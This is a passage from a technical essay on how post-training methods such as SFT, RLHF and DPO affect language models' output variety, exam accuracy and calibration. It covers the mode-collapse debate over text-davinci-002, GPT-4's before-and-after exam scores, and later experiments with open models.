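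*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) also studies model merging, but as a way to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in models that are already assistants. It treats this as separate from the alignment tax, which concerns abilities learned in pretraining.

Averaging with the SFT model is also unlikely to restore performance lost during SFT, which in InstructGPT's case would include most of the decline on zero-shot DROP.

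## A loss of variety blamed on the wrong training method

People can easily blame RLHF for an effect of SFT, and the best-known case concerns variety, not accuracy. In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published the essay "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" on the forum LessWrong. "Mode collapse" already described a fault in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model that often learns to produce only a few of the outputs it should. The essay did a lot to popularize the term for language models, but it attributed the loss of variety to RLHF, which OpenAI hadn't used on the model in question.

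### Near-certain answers and the number 97

The model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to its customers. janus compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model.

When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 tended to reply that there is no one answer to this question and that each individual has to decide. It often gave the next word of this reply a probability above 99%. janus then tried to change where the reply went by editing it partway through. One edit inserted the claim that people who think bugs are real are naively mistaking shadows for substance, but the model still finished with the same last sentence, word for word. janus called such endings "attractors".

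The effect was weaker than a reader of the essay might think. A commenter who reran the question found that the model's reply began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with some version of "There is no simple answer" about 36% of the time. When the commenter asked it to be clear and concise, the model gave a straightforward answer more than 95% of the time.

The random numbers are harder to dismiss. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Over many rewordings of the request, its top choice usually had a probability of between 10% and 70%, and was usually 97, 33 or 42. If the prompt said that the number came from a fair die, the model favored the highest number on the die. (One format did produce a fairly even spread. When janus laid the request out as a session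 with the programming language Python, text-davinci-002 gave more even numbers than davinci.)

Perhaps the training had only sharpened the model's existing preferences. Users can sharpen or flatten them at will with the temperature setting, $T$, which turns each option's probability $p(i)$ into

$$p_T(i)=\frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 makes likely options likelier, and one above 1 evens out their probabilities. If training had only sharpened the probabilities, a higher temperature would undo it. When janus raised the temperature to 1.4, the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text degenerated into nonsense before any sensible variety came back. Sharpening also never changes the order of the options, so it can turn a slight lead for 42 into a huge one but can't move 97 ahead of 42. The training had therefore changed which numbers the model favored as well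 as how strongly it favored them.

janus concluded that RLHF was responsible. The essay had some real RLHF cases to support this, including an anecdote about an OpenAI model trained too hard to raise a score for positive sentiment. That model ended up steering every story to a wedding party. The diagnosis was also in circulation before the essay. In an earlier forum discussion, someone had been puzzled to see text-davinci-002 put more than 90% of its probability on option J of a multiple-choice question. A commenter replied that such confidence was "almost certainly" due to RLHF.

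### What OpenAI had actually done

Later that month janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had said that OpenAI didn't train text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and new documentation from OpenAI soon confirmed it. The company had used a method it called FeedME, which is SFT on answers written by people and on answers from earlier models that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for quality. OpenAI used RLHF with PPO for the next model, text-davinci-003, which it released after the essay appeared.

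janus couldn't remember how the assumption had hardened into a fact. For months janus had talked with dozens of people about the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF", some of whom seemed likely to know, and had perhaps taken their failure to object as confirmation. The explanation was also an attractive one. Pretraining rewards a model for being as uncertain as the evidence warrants, whereas reinforcement learning is known for destroying variety, so near-certainty about an arbitrary phrase looked like the work of reinforcement learning. janus apologized for spreading the error and took "due to RLHF" out of the title, but left the body of the essay as it was, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it gave RLHF as the training method.

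OpenAI's own writing made the mistake easy. The InstructGPT paper describes RLHF, and the company's documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. A side note in a blog post said that the models available to customers used a "similar but slightly different" training method. People were still arguing about this in 2025. A post titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* accuses the company of lying, or at least of seriously misleading people, for ten months of 2022. One reply says OpenAI never explicitly made the false claim but did little as an organization to clear up the confusion.

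The correction doesn't fully rule out RLHF as the cause, though. When asked where the highly rated samples came from, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. Some of those models may have been trained with RLHF. If RLHF had made them favor certain phrases and numbers, text-davinci-002 could have picked up the same tendency by imitating their samples during SFT. Leike didn't specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

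FeedME also closely resembles the rejection sampling that Lin and colleagues treated as a simple form of RLHF, except that people rather than a reward model chose the good answers. Both methods train the model to imitate text that was selected as good, so the distinction between SFT and RLHF is less sharp here than it sounds.

### Does the RLHF model collapse too?

The release of text-davinci-003 allowed a more direct test, and researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, posted one on LessWrong in March 2023. They argued that RLHF doesn't cause more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. They compared the SFT model text-davinci-002, the RLHF model text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, the base model from which OpenAI had made both. (They had first used davinci, until commenters told them that it was the wrong base model.)

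Their measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options:

$$H=-\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i)$$

A model that gives each of the 101 integers from 0 to 100 the same probability has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If it puts 70% of the probability on 97 and spreads the rest evenly over the other integers, the entropy is 2.9 bits. If it always outputs 97, the entropy is zero.

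On janus's first prompt, the RLHF model didn't collapse to 97. Over four prompts that asked for a number, the base model showed no consistent tendency to have higher entropy than the other two. The researchers also reran another of janus's examples, a story in which a lawyer hired to represent an AI system kept walking out. The original davinci wrote the same thing. In six of ten attempts somebody left within five lines, and most of the others got stuck repeating themselves. (They ran this at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive.)

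They also gave a theoretical reason. RLHF normally has a KL penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and two distributions that are close in this sense can't differ much in entropy. SFT usually has no such penalty. They admitted that this bound might be too loose to matter in practice.

OpenAI released its GPT-4 report just after the researchers finished, and they qualified their position in a note citing the report's calibration results as an example of an RLHF model with lower entropy. They still maintained that the effect was less clear-cut than people on the forum believed, and that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

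One commenter objected that the researchers had measured the wrong thing, because entropy over the next token can stay high while the content is always the same. A model that ends every story with a wedding could have normal token entropy, since it may reach the wedding in many ways, each worded differently. The commenter had found text-davinci-003 hopeless at varied poetry, while text-davinci-002 had no trouble with it, and suggested comparing the meanings of whole answers by converting each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distances between them. The researchers replied that they had tried this and given up because the tool gave large distances between answers that were plainly similar.

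I think the objection is right about open-ended writing, but it doesn't make the original evidence valid. A random number is only about one token long, so token entropy is a good measure of how much those answers vary.

### Controlled experiments

OpenAI's models were poorly suited to settling this, because outsiders knew neither the data nor the exact training. For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained their own. They applied SFT to LLaMA, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter base model, using about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on 64,000 comparisons of summaries, then ran PPO from the SFT model with a KL penalty of 0.05. They also tested "best-of-16", in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one.

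For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries per model and scored how much the summaries differed. One score counted distinct word sequences, and another compared embeddings. A third used a separate model to judge whether the summaries contradicted or implied one another. On the first two scores, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than those of the SFT model it was trained from. The third showed no meaningful difference.

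Kirk and colleagues then took one summary from each of many posts and measured how much the summaries differed. This test is closer to the wedding parties example, where a model writes the same way whatever the prompt. RLHF reduced this kind of variety too, but only slightly. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded SFT on the word and embedding scores, so the reward model can't be the whole cause, and something about the reinforcement learning itself contributes. Kirk and colleagues cite janus's essay as the source of the hypothesis and call their result the first rigorous demonstration of this effect from RLHF. The hypothesis may be right even though janus's main evidence came from the wrong kind of model.

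The team found no meaningful differences in variety, however, among models trained to follow general instructions, possibly because its variety scores suit short texts and those models wrote long ones. It also didn't report the base model's variety, so the experiment can't show how much SFT had already removed. The RLHF models did the task better, as judged by GPT-4, which preferred their answers to the SFT model's on both familiar and new kinds of input.

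*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 ICLR workshop paper, examines the training pipeline stage by stage. It separates the variety in a model's next-token predictions from the variety in its finished outputs, the distinction the LessWrong commenter had asked for. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so a model can look collapsed by one measure but not the other.

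*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown so far. It compares three versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. The "Think" version learned to reason from long worked solutions written by two other models. The "Instruct" version learned to answer directly, from more varied sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The "RL-Zero" version had only RLVR, applied directly to the base model. The table shows the change in variety at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100. Variety was measured using embeddings and averaged over 15 tasks.

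| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

DPO, the only preference training here, removed 4 points of variety from Think and 23 from Instruct. SFT caused most of the loss in both. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. Imitating two teachers left Think with so little variety that DPO could remove hardly any more, whereas Instruct still had some to lose. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and recovered part of the variety that model had lost. On a few maths and code tasks, DPO increased variety slightly.

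Someone who compared only the base model with the finished assistant would have seen about two thirds of the variety disappear and could easily have blamed preference training for all of it. That would have been the same mistake people made about text-davinci-002, but in this case the data needed to catch it were available.

### Why the training objective narrows the answers

The LessWrong researchers had said they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) has since supplied one. The argument starts from the formula behind DPO, which gives the best possible model under the RLHF objective.

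Take two answers to the same prompt and divide the probability that this ideal model, $\pi^*$, gives to one by the probability that it gives to the other. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose first that the two answers are equally likely under the starting model. Then only the exponential matters, and a small difference in reward makes one answer far more likely than the other. With OpenAI's penalty of $\beta=0.02$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely. Yet at a gap of 0.1, a judge's choice between the two is close to a coin toss, so the model ends up giving one answer almost every time even though people can barely rank the two. With Anthropic's 0.001, the ratio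 would be $e^{100}$, although training stops long before a model gets near that.

RLVR gives equal rewards to two solutions that reach the right answer. The exponential is then 1, so the ratio is the same as in the starting model. The ideal RLVR model therefore keeps any narrowing among correct solutions that SFT caused. If the SFT model used one correct method 99 times as often as another, the ideal RLVR model does too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

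On this account, collapse would occur even if the training algorithm worked perfectly, so GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards rather than the algorithm. For two good answers to come out equally likely, the rarer one needs an extra reward of $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. For the 99-to-1 case with $\beta=0.02$, that is only about 0.09. They report that adjusting rewards this way increased variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

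*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to support the opposite conclusion, proving that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but nobody will ever see an answer whose probability is $10^{-40}$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing this pressure and needing careful tuning. I find this view more useful. It also answers the LessWrong argument that the penalty should protect variety, because the penalty may be far too weak at the strengths developers use.

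When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries for a given post became even less varied, and their quality fell too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty opposes collapse, since a stronger penalty should then restore some variety. The prediction may have failed because the formula describes where training would end if it ran to perfection, and real runs stop well short of that, but nobody has shown this.

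### When variety matters for reasoning

A loss of variety does not by itself show that a model reasons worse. Whether it hurts on a maths problem depends on how many attempts the model gets and how those attempts are then used.

If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

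Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a test, and another always solves the same 60% of the problems and always fails the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 50% on average and the second scores 60%. With 16 attempts, the first solves nearly every problem and the second still solves 60%. Training that turned the first model into the second would look like progress on an ordinary benchmark, but it would give much worse results to someone who generates many solutions and uses a program to pick out a correct one.

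*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports a similar loss, which again begins in SFT. As models go through SFT on reasoning tasks, their success with one attempt improves, but their success with many attempts rapidly deteriorates, and later reinforcement learning doesn't restore it. This happens because the model settles on a single line of reasoning and a single final answer for each question.

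When no program can check the answers, people often take a majority vote over the model's attempts. Variety helps if the mistakes are scattered. If a model is right 40% of the time and its other attempts are divided among a dozen different wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always win the vote. But if the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer will nearly always win, and more attempts make this more likely.

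A loss of variety can also be harmless even with many attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that 16 answers from the finished Olmo models contained hardly more variety than one. But every model they tested, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 tries. With a single try, the base model solved 56% and Think 93%. Much of the variety lost on this test came from wrong answers. On other tasks, the correct answers also became more alike. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions about format, about 83% of the drop in variety remained when the team counted only correct outputs. On a set of short programming problems, 38% remained.

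Bai and colleagues' pass@k results for code agree with the GSM8K results. Their largest RLHF model may have lost some variety, but it kept the kind that helps a model find working programs.

When a model gets only one attempt at a question, variety has no value in itself. A commenter on janus's essay gave the example of a user who asks whether a claim is true when the model's probability for it is 80%. A model that always replies "Probably" serves that user better than one that says "Yes" four times out of five and "No" the fifth time. A collapsed model is a problem for someone who wants story ideas or random numbers, but not for a student who asks once for the solution to an equation. OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT took a single answer at temperature 0, so a loss of variety alone couldn't have lowered those scores.

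## Calibration and exam scores in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) contains two comparisons of GPT-4 before and after post-training (all training after pretraining) that seem at first to conflict. The caption for a pair of plots includes the statement that "post-training hurts calibration significantly". In an appendix on multiple-choice exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%.

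Both results can be true, because the exams measured accuracy and the plots measured calibration. Only the exam scores are direct evidence of whether preference training makes a model reason worse.

### The exam scores

OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on both models. The prompt contained questions from a similar exam with worked explanations and answers, and each model then wrote its own explanation of up to 512 tokens before choosing a letter. This was a much fairer test of reasoning than OpenAI's InstructGPT tests, which cut answers off at the first line break. The examples also showed the base model what kind of answer to write, so it didn't need to be good at following instructions.

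Some individual scores changed much more than the average, in both directions. Thirteen scores rose after RLHF and fifteen fell. The table shows nine of these changes. OpenAI gave only percentages for most of the nine, so the last column assumes that each exam paper had its usual number of questions, which is consistent with the percentages.

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
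|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 of 58 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 of 40 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 of 45 |
| AP Statistics | 60.0% | 62.5% | +1 of 40 |
| AMC 10 (maths competition) | 28.0% | 24.0% | −1 of 25 |
| AMC 12 (maths competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 of 25 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 of 60 |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 of 60 |
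| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −8 of 60 |

Across the six maths exams, the base and RLHF models each answered 142 of 233 questions correctly. The RLHF model did worse on the SAT and calculus exams but better on the GRE and AMC 12, so quoting only some of the scores could make RLHF appear to either harm or improve mathematical performance.

Most of the individual changes are probably noise. On a 60-question paper, chance moves a score in the middle of the range by about 6 points either way, and the difference between two such scores by up to 9. The chemistry olympiad's rise of 11.6 points is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement. The average change over all the exams is more reliable. Judging by how much the 28 changes vary, it lies between a loss of about 2 points and a gain of about 3. That range would comfortably pass a test like Yuan's, which set a margin of five points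 in advance.

So RLHF didn't noticeably damage GPT-4's ability to answer exam questions that need at most a few hundred words of working. This is good evidence against the blunt claim that preference training harms reasoning, at least for a large model, but it has several gaps.

The hardest maths exams provide very little evidence about whether RLHF harms reasoning. AMC questions have five options, so guessing scores 20% on average, and the base model scored 20% on AMC 12. RLHF can't reduce a model's ability to solve problems that it couldn't solve before. Other exams mostly test knowledge, and three of the 28 are sommelier theory exams, each of which counts as much toward the average as calculus does.

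Some questions also refer to diagrams that the model couldn't see. Its RLHF scores in the appendix match the scores given elsewhere in the report for the text-only version of GPT-4, such as 38 out of 60 on the chemistry olympiad. On AP Statistics, text-only models commonly failed by replying that they couldn't determine the answer without the graph. That reply is sensible, but a guess would have had a better chance of scoring.

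OpenAI didn't compare the two models on questions that require a written answer, because its way of posing those questions probably favored a model that follows instructions. It also didn't publish a before-and-after comparison on GSM8K. GPT-4's well-known 92.0% on GSM8K is the base model's score, and that model's pretraining data included part of the benchmark's training set.

OpenAI also withheld nearly all details of the training between the base model and the finished one, so the averages can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any SFT.

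### Expected calibration error

OpenAI made the calibration plots from part of MMLU. For each question, it recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It then grouped the options by probability and calculated how often those in each group were correct. The base model's probabilities nearly matched these frequencies, but the post-trained model's were much further off.

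Researchers usually summarize such a plot in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, give the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

To compute the ECE, we sort the model's $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, typically ten of equal width. $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The ECE is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

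The model in the earlier example gets 70 questions out of 100 right both before and after training. If it is equally confident in every answer, all its predictions fall into one bin, and the ECE is the absolute difference between its accuracy and its confidence. At 70% confidence, the ECE is zero. At 95% confidence, it is $|0.70-0.95|=0.25$.

Simple sharpening of the probabilities can produce such a rise in confidence. Imagine that the model gave its favorite option 70% and the other three 10% each. If training has the same effect as halving the temperature, each probability is squared and then rescaled, and the favorite ends up with

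$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+3\times0.1^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.52}\approx 94\%$$

The model's top choice stays the same, so people who use only that choice see no difference. The change harms people who rely on the model's confidence, for example by accepting answers rated above 90% and checking the rest by hand. They would have checked every answer before training, but afterwards they would accept them all, including 30 wrong ones.

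A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 70% of questions right and gives 70% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Overconfidence could harm reasoning too. Just before reporting the calibration result, OpenAI says that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and doesn't double-check its work when a mistake is likely. If a model checks its steps only when its confidence in them is low, training that raises its confidence would leave more mistakes uncaught. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't test it. The calibration plots show the probabilities of single answer letters, and the exam scores, which did involve written working, didn't fall.

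### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's plots can't separate RLHF from SFT either, but later experiments with open models have tried to.

Zhu and colleagues blame SFT for the loss of calibration. They trained LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set of 11,000 conversations written by volunteers. When comparing the two, they cut the sets to the same size. They then measured ECE on MMLU, on predicting the next token of ordinary text and on predicting the names in sentences from Wikipedia. SFT on Alpaca harmed calibration more than SFT on OpenAssistant, and the harm from Alpaca grew with longer training. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but further passes made its calibration worse. Accuracy stayed roughly stable.

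They suspect that the difference comes from the variety of the data. Alpaca was generated from only 175 human-written tasks, so many of its examples are similar, and a model trained repeatedly on a narrow set of answers becomes overconfident in them.

Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model, using PPO and a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of other models' answers. The ECE stayed about the same after three passes. They concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been through SFT.

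Two choices in the experiment weaken that conclusion. To save computation, they ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. In the same paper, they found that LoRA greatly reduces the damage from SFT, so it may well have reduced the damage from RLHF too. They also began RLHF from the model that SFT had harmed most, which was already far too confident and so had less room to get worse.

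Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, reached nearly the opposite result. They compared the base model Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and that SFT version after DPO. The DPO model was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT models were much better.

They also measured confidence differently. Open questions have no answer letters whose probabilities can be measured, and the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They therefore had the model answer each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. By this measure, overconfidence is closely related to mode collapse, since a model that gives the same answer every time has a confidence of 100%.

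### Why the loss function matters

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss that each stage minimizes. Pretraining and SFT both use cross-entropy, which is a proper loss. A proper loss is lowest, on average, when the probability a model assigns to each answer matches how often that answer is correct.

To see how this works, take a large batch of yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, and suppose that its preferred answer is right with probability $q$. If the model gives that answer a probability of $c$, its average cross-entropy loss is

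$$L(c)=-q\ln c-(1-q)\ln(1-c)$$

The loss is lowest at $c=q$, where its derivative is zero. With $q=0.7$, a model that claims 70% has a loss of 0.61 and one that claims 95% has a loss of 0.93. Training on cross-entropy therefore pushes an overconfident model back toward 70%.

A reward for good answers works differently. Give the model one point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and its average reward on the same questions is

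$$0.7\,c+0.3\,(1-c)=0.3+0.4\,c$$

This keeps rising until $c$ reaches 1, so the best policy is to give the more likely answer every time, much as a person would in an exam. The KL penalty weakens this effect only slightly. In the earlier formula for the ideal RLHF model, the reward multiplies the odds on the preferred answer by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a starting probability of 70% becomes 99.2%.

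This calculation assumes a judge who always prefers the correct answer, so the overconfidence doesn't depend on flawed human preferences, and RLVR creates the same pressure toward it. The argument also applies to DPO, which has the same ideal solution as RLHF.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidence, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its cross-entropy loss. The rest of their theory is a conjecture with partial support. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn, and that the model can predict what kind of answer it will give before it starts to write. They see no reason to expect a model to stay calibrated after reinforcement learning or DPO, but they don't claim that either must break calibration.

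The theory is also consistent with the harm that Zhu and colleagues found from SFT. It predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and a few passes through Alpaca's narrow set of examples would do little to keep a model calibrated on law or physics exams.

A third set of measurements suggests that both stages contribute. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B that the research institute Ai2 had released after successive stages of training. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the ECE was 14.9% after SFT, 25.1% after DPO and 25.2% after RLVR. The comparison includes no figure for the base model, but the older Llama-3-8B base model had an ECE of 9.5% on the same test. If Llama-3.1's was similar, SFT added about 5 points and DPO about 10.

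Preference training does seem to make models overconfident, and probably more so than SFT on good data. But the evidence comes from only two families of small models, both trained with DPO, so it is weaker than readers might expect from how confidently people cite OpenAI's plots. The only one of these experiments to isolate PPO, which InstructGPT used, found almost no effect, and it was also the one that used LoRA.

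### Confidence after a chain of thought

OpenAI's plots show calibration when the model answers with a letter right away. Calibration after the model has worked through a problem is more relevant to reasoning, and even base models are badly calibrated in that case.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and a harder one, and two sets of factual questions. They asked each model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short answers, including the smallest models and including on maths. When the same models wrote out their reasoning on the maths problems, they were poorly calibrated.

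They were underconfident, however. Suppose a base model attempts a word problem 50 times, gets the correct answer in 30 attempts and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other 20. Its confidence in the most common answer is only 60%, but the most common answer is nearly always right on problems like this, so the model is underconfident. Assistants with a chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder maths.

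The theory predicts this breakdown. A model that has to work out an answer step by step can't predict that answer at the start, so it can't adjust its first words to match how likely it is to be right. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small LoRA add-ons for base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. The models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also the well-calibrated ones.

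A base model's good calibration on multiple-choice letters doesn't carry over to multi-step problems, and neither does the simple claim that preference training harms calibration. On GSM8K, preference training could even improve the calibration of an underconfident model by making it more certain.

### Undoing the loss

If overconfidence came only from sharpening, raising the temperature would reverse it. In the example above, halving the temperature turned 70% into 94%, and doubling it turns 94% back into 70%. Before GPT-4 came out, Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that an RLHF model looked poorly calibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment fixed much of the problem.

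Temperature scaling normally requires a set of questions with known answers. It picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on those questions.

Luo and colleagues found a way to choose the temperature without the known answers. Their method picks the temperature at which the assistant's probabilities best match the base model's, using only the questions on which the two models choose the same option.

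They need that restriction because the base model's confidence applies to its own choice. Suppose the base model's top answer is B and it gives C only 20%, while the assistant has learned to choose C and is usually right. Matching the base model would lower the assistant's confidence in a good answer to 20%. That is below chance on a four-option question, and Luo and colleagues prove that the best-matching temperature for such a question is infinite. Even a few of these questions can push the overall temperature far too high.

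The table gives the average ECE that Luo and colleagues measured over the 57 subjects of MMLU. "Stated in words" means the researchers asked the model how confident it was and used the number it gave.

| Assistant | Untreated | Stated in words | Temperature set with known answers | Temperature set with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 16.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.7% | 25.5% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
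| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.2% | 27.2% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.9% | 11.2% | 8.4% | 7.8% |

Changing one number per subject removed between a third and two thirds of the error. A base model can even help calibrate an assistant that was not trained from it. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, to calibrate OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions, which cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%.

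These figures alone don't prove that the assistants' confidence still distinguished doubtful answers from reliable ones, because lowering every confidence score to the average accuracy would also reduce the ECE. But Luo and colleagues measured accuracy on only the answers whose recalibrated confidence exceeded a threshold. It was higher than the models' original accuracy at every threshold, and the gap grew as the threshold rose. Post-training had evidently preserved much of the information about which answers were doubtful and mostly distorted the scale of the confidence scores.

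*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that the confidence RLHF models state in words is often better calibrated than their probabilities. In the table above, stated confidence was better calibrated for only one of the four assistants, and it was much worse for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. Asking a model for its confidence therefore doesn't seem to give better calibration for every model or every kind of question.

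One can also train a model to be calibrated. Damani and colleagues did so in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), with a method called RLCR in which the model states a confidence $s$ along with its answer. It receives one point for a correct answer, minus a penalty known as the Brier score, which is the squared distance between $s$ and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong). If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

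$$p-\big[p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2\big]=p^2-(s-p)^2$$

The reward is highest when the model states its true chance of success, $s=p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which grows as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 70% of the time averages a reward of 0.49 per question if it states 70% confidence, but only about 0.43 if it states 95%. In principle, this reward creates no conflict between accuracy and honesty about uncertainty.

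Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that such methods severely reduce models' ability, because the models become too conservative and sacrifice accuracy to avoid penalties. This criticism needs independent confirmation, since Damani and colleagues reported no loss of accuracy and Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. If the loss is real, it must come from how training happens in practice, because the formula doesn't reward it.

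Their own experiments separate accuracy from calibration more directly, although they involve no preference training. The experiments use on-policy distillation, in which one model serves as both student and teacher. The student writes an answer from the question alone. The teacher is also given the solution, or feedback on an attempt, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities at each step of the student's answer. Because the teacher has the solution, it is almost certain of the answer, and the student learns to copy that certainty without having the information that justifies it.

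Zhang and colleagues changed only the confidence stated in the training text. They had the student attempt each question several times and replaced the original confidence with the fraction of attempts that succeeded. If five of eight attempts succeeded, the stated confidence would be about 0.63.

On science questions, ordinary distillation brought Qwen3-8B to an accuracy of about 81% with an average stated confidence of 94%. Training with the replaced confidence gave an accuracy of about 80% and an average stated confidence of 77%. Changing a few tokens at the end of each training example thus lowered stated confidence by 17 points with little change in accuracy.

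The starting model had been far more overconfident than either, with 90% confidence and 31% accuracy. Ordinary distillation narrowed that gap by raising accuracy almost 50 points, while confidence rose by only 4. The repair worked less well on another model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its confidence on the same science questions fell from 95% to 87%, but its accuracy was only about 64%.

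## Unicorns, prime numbers and chess in public tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4

In 2023, three public tests of OpenAI's models also helped persuade people that further training had made a model less capable. The tests involved a drawing of a unicorn, a list of prime numbers and games of chess. OpenAI had said little about how it trained these models, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the models in each comparison had the same starting point or differed only in preference training. But two of the tests led to follow-up work that shows how a model can seem to lose an ability it still has.

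### A unicorn that got worse

Sébastien Bubeck's group at Microsoft Research had access to GPT-4 for months before its release in March 2023. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck described waking up one night and asking the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. He was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online for the model to copy.

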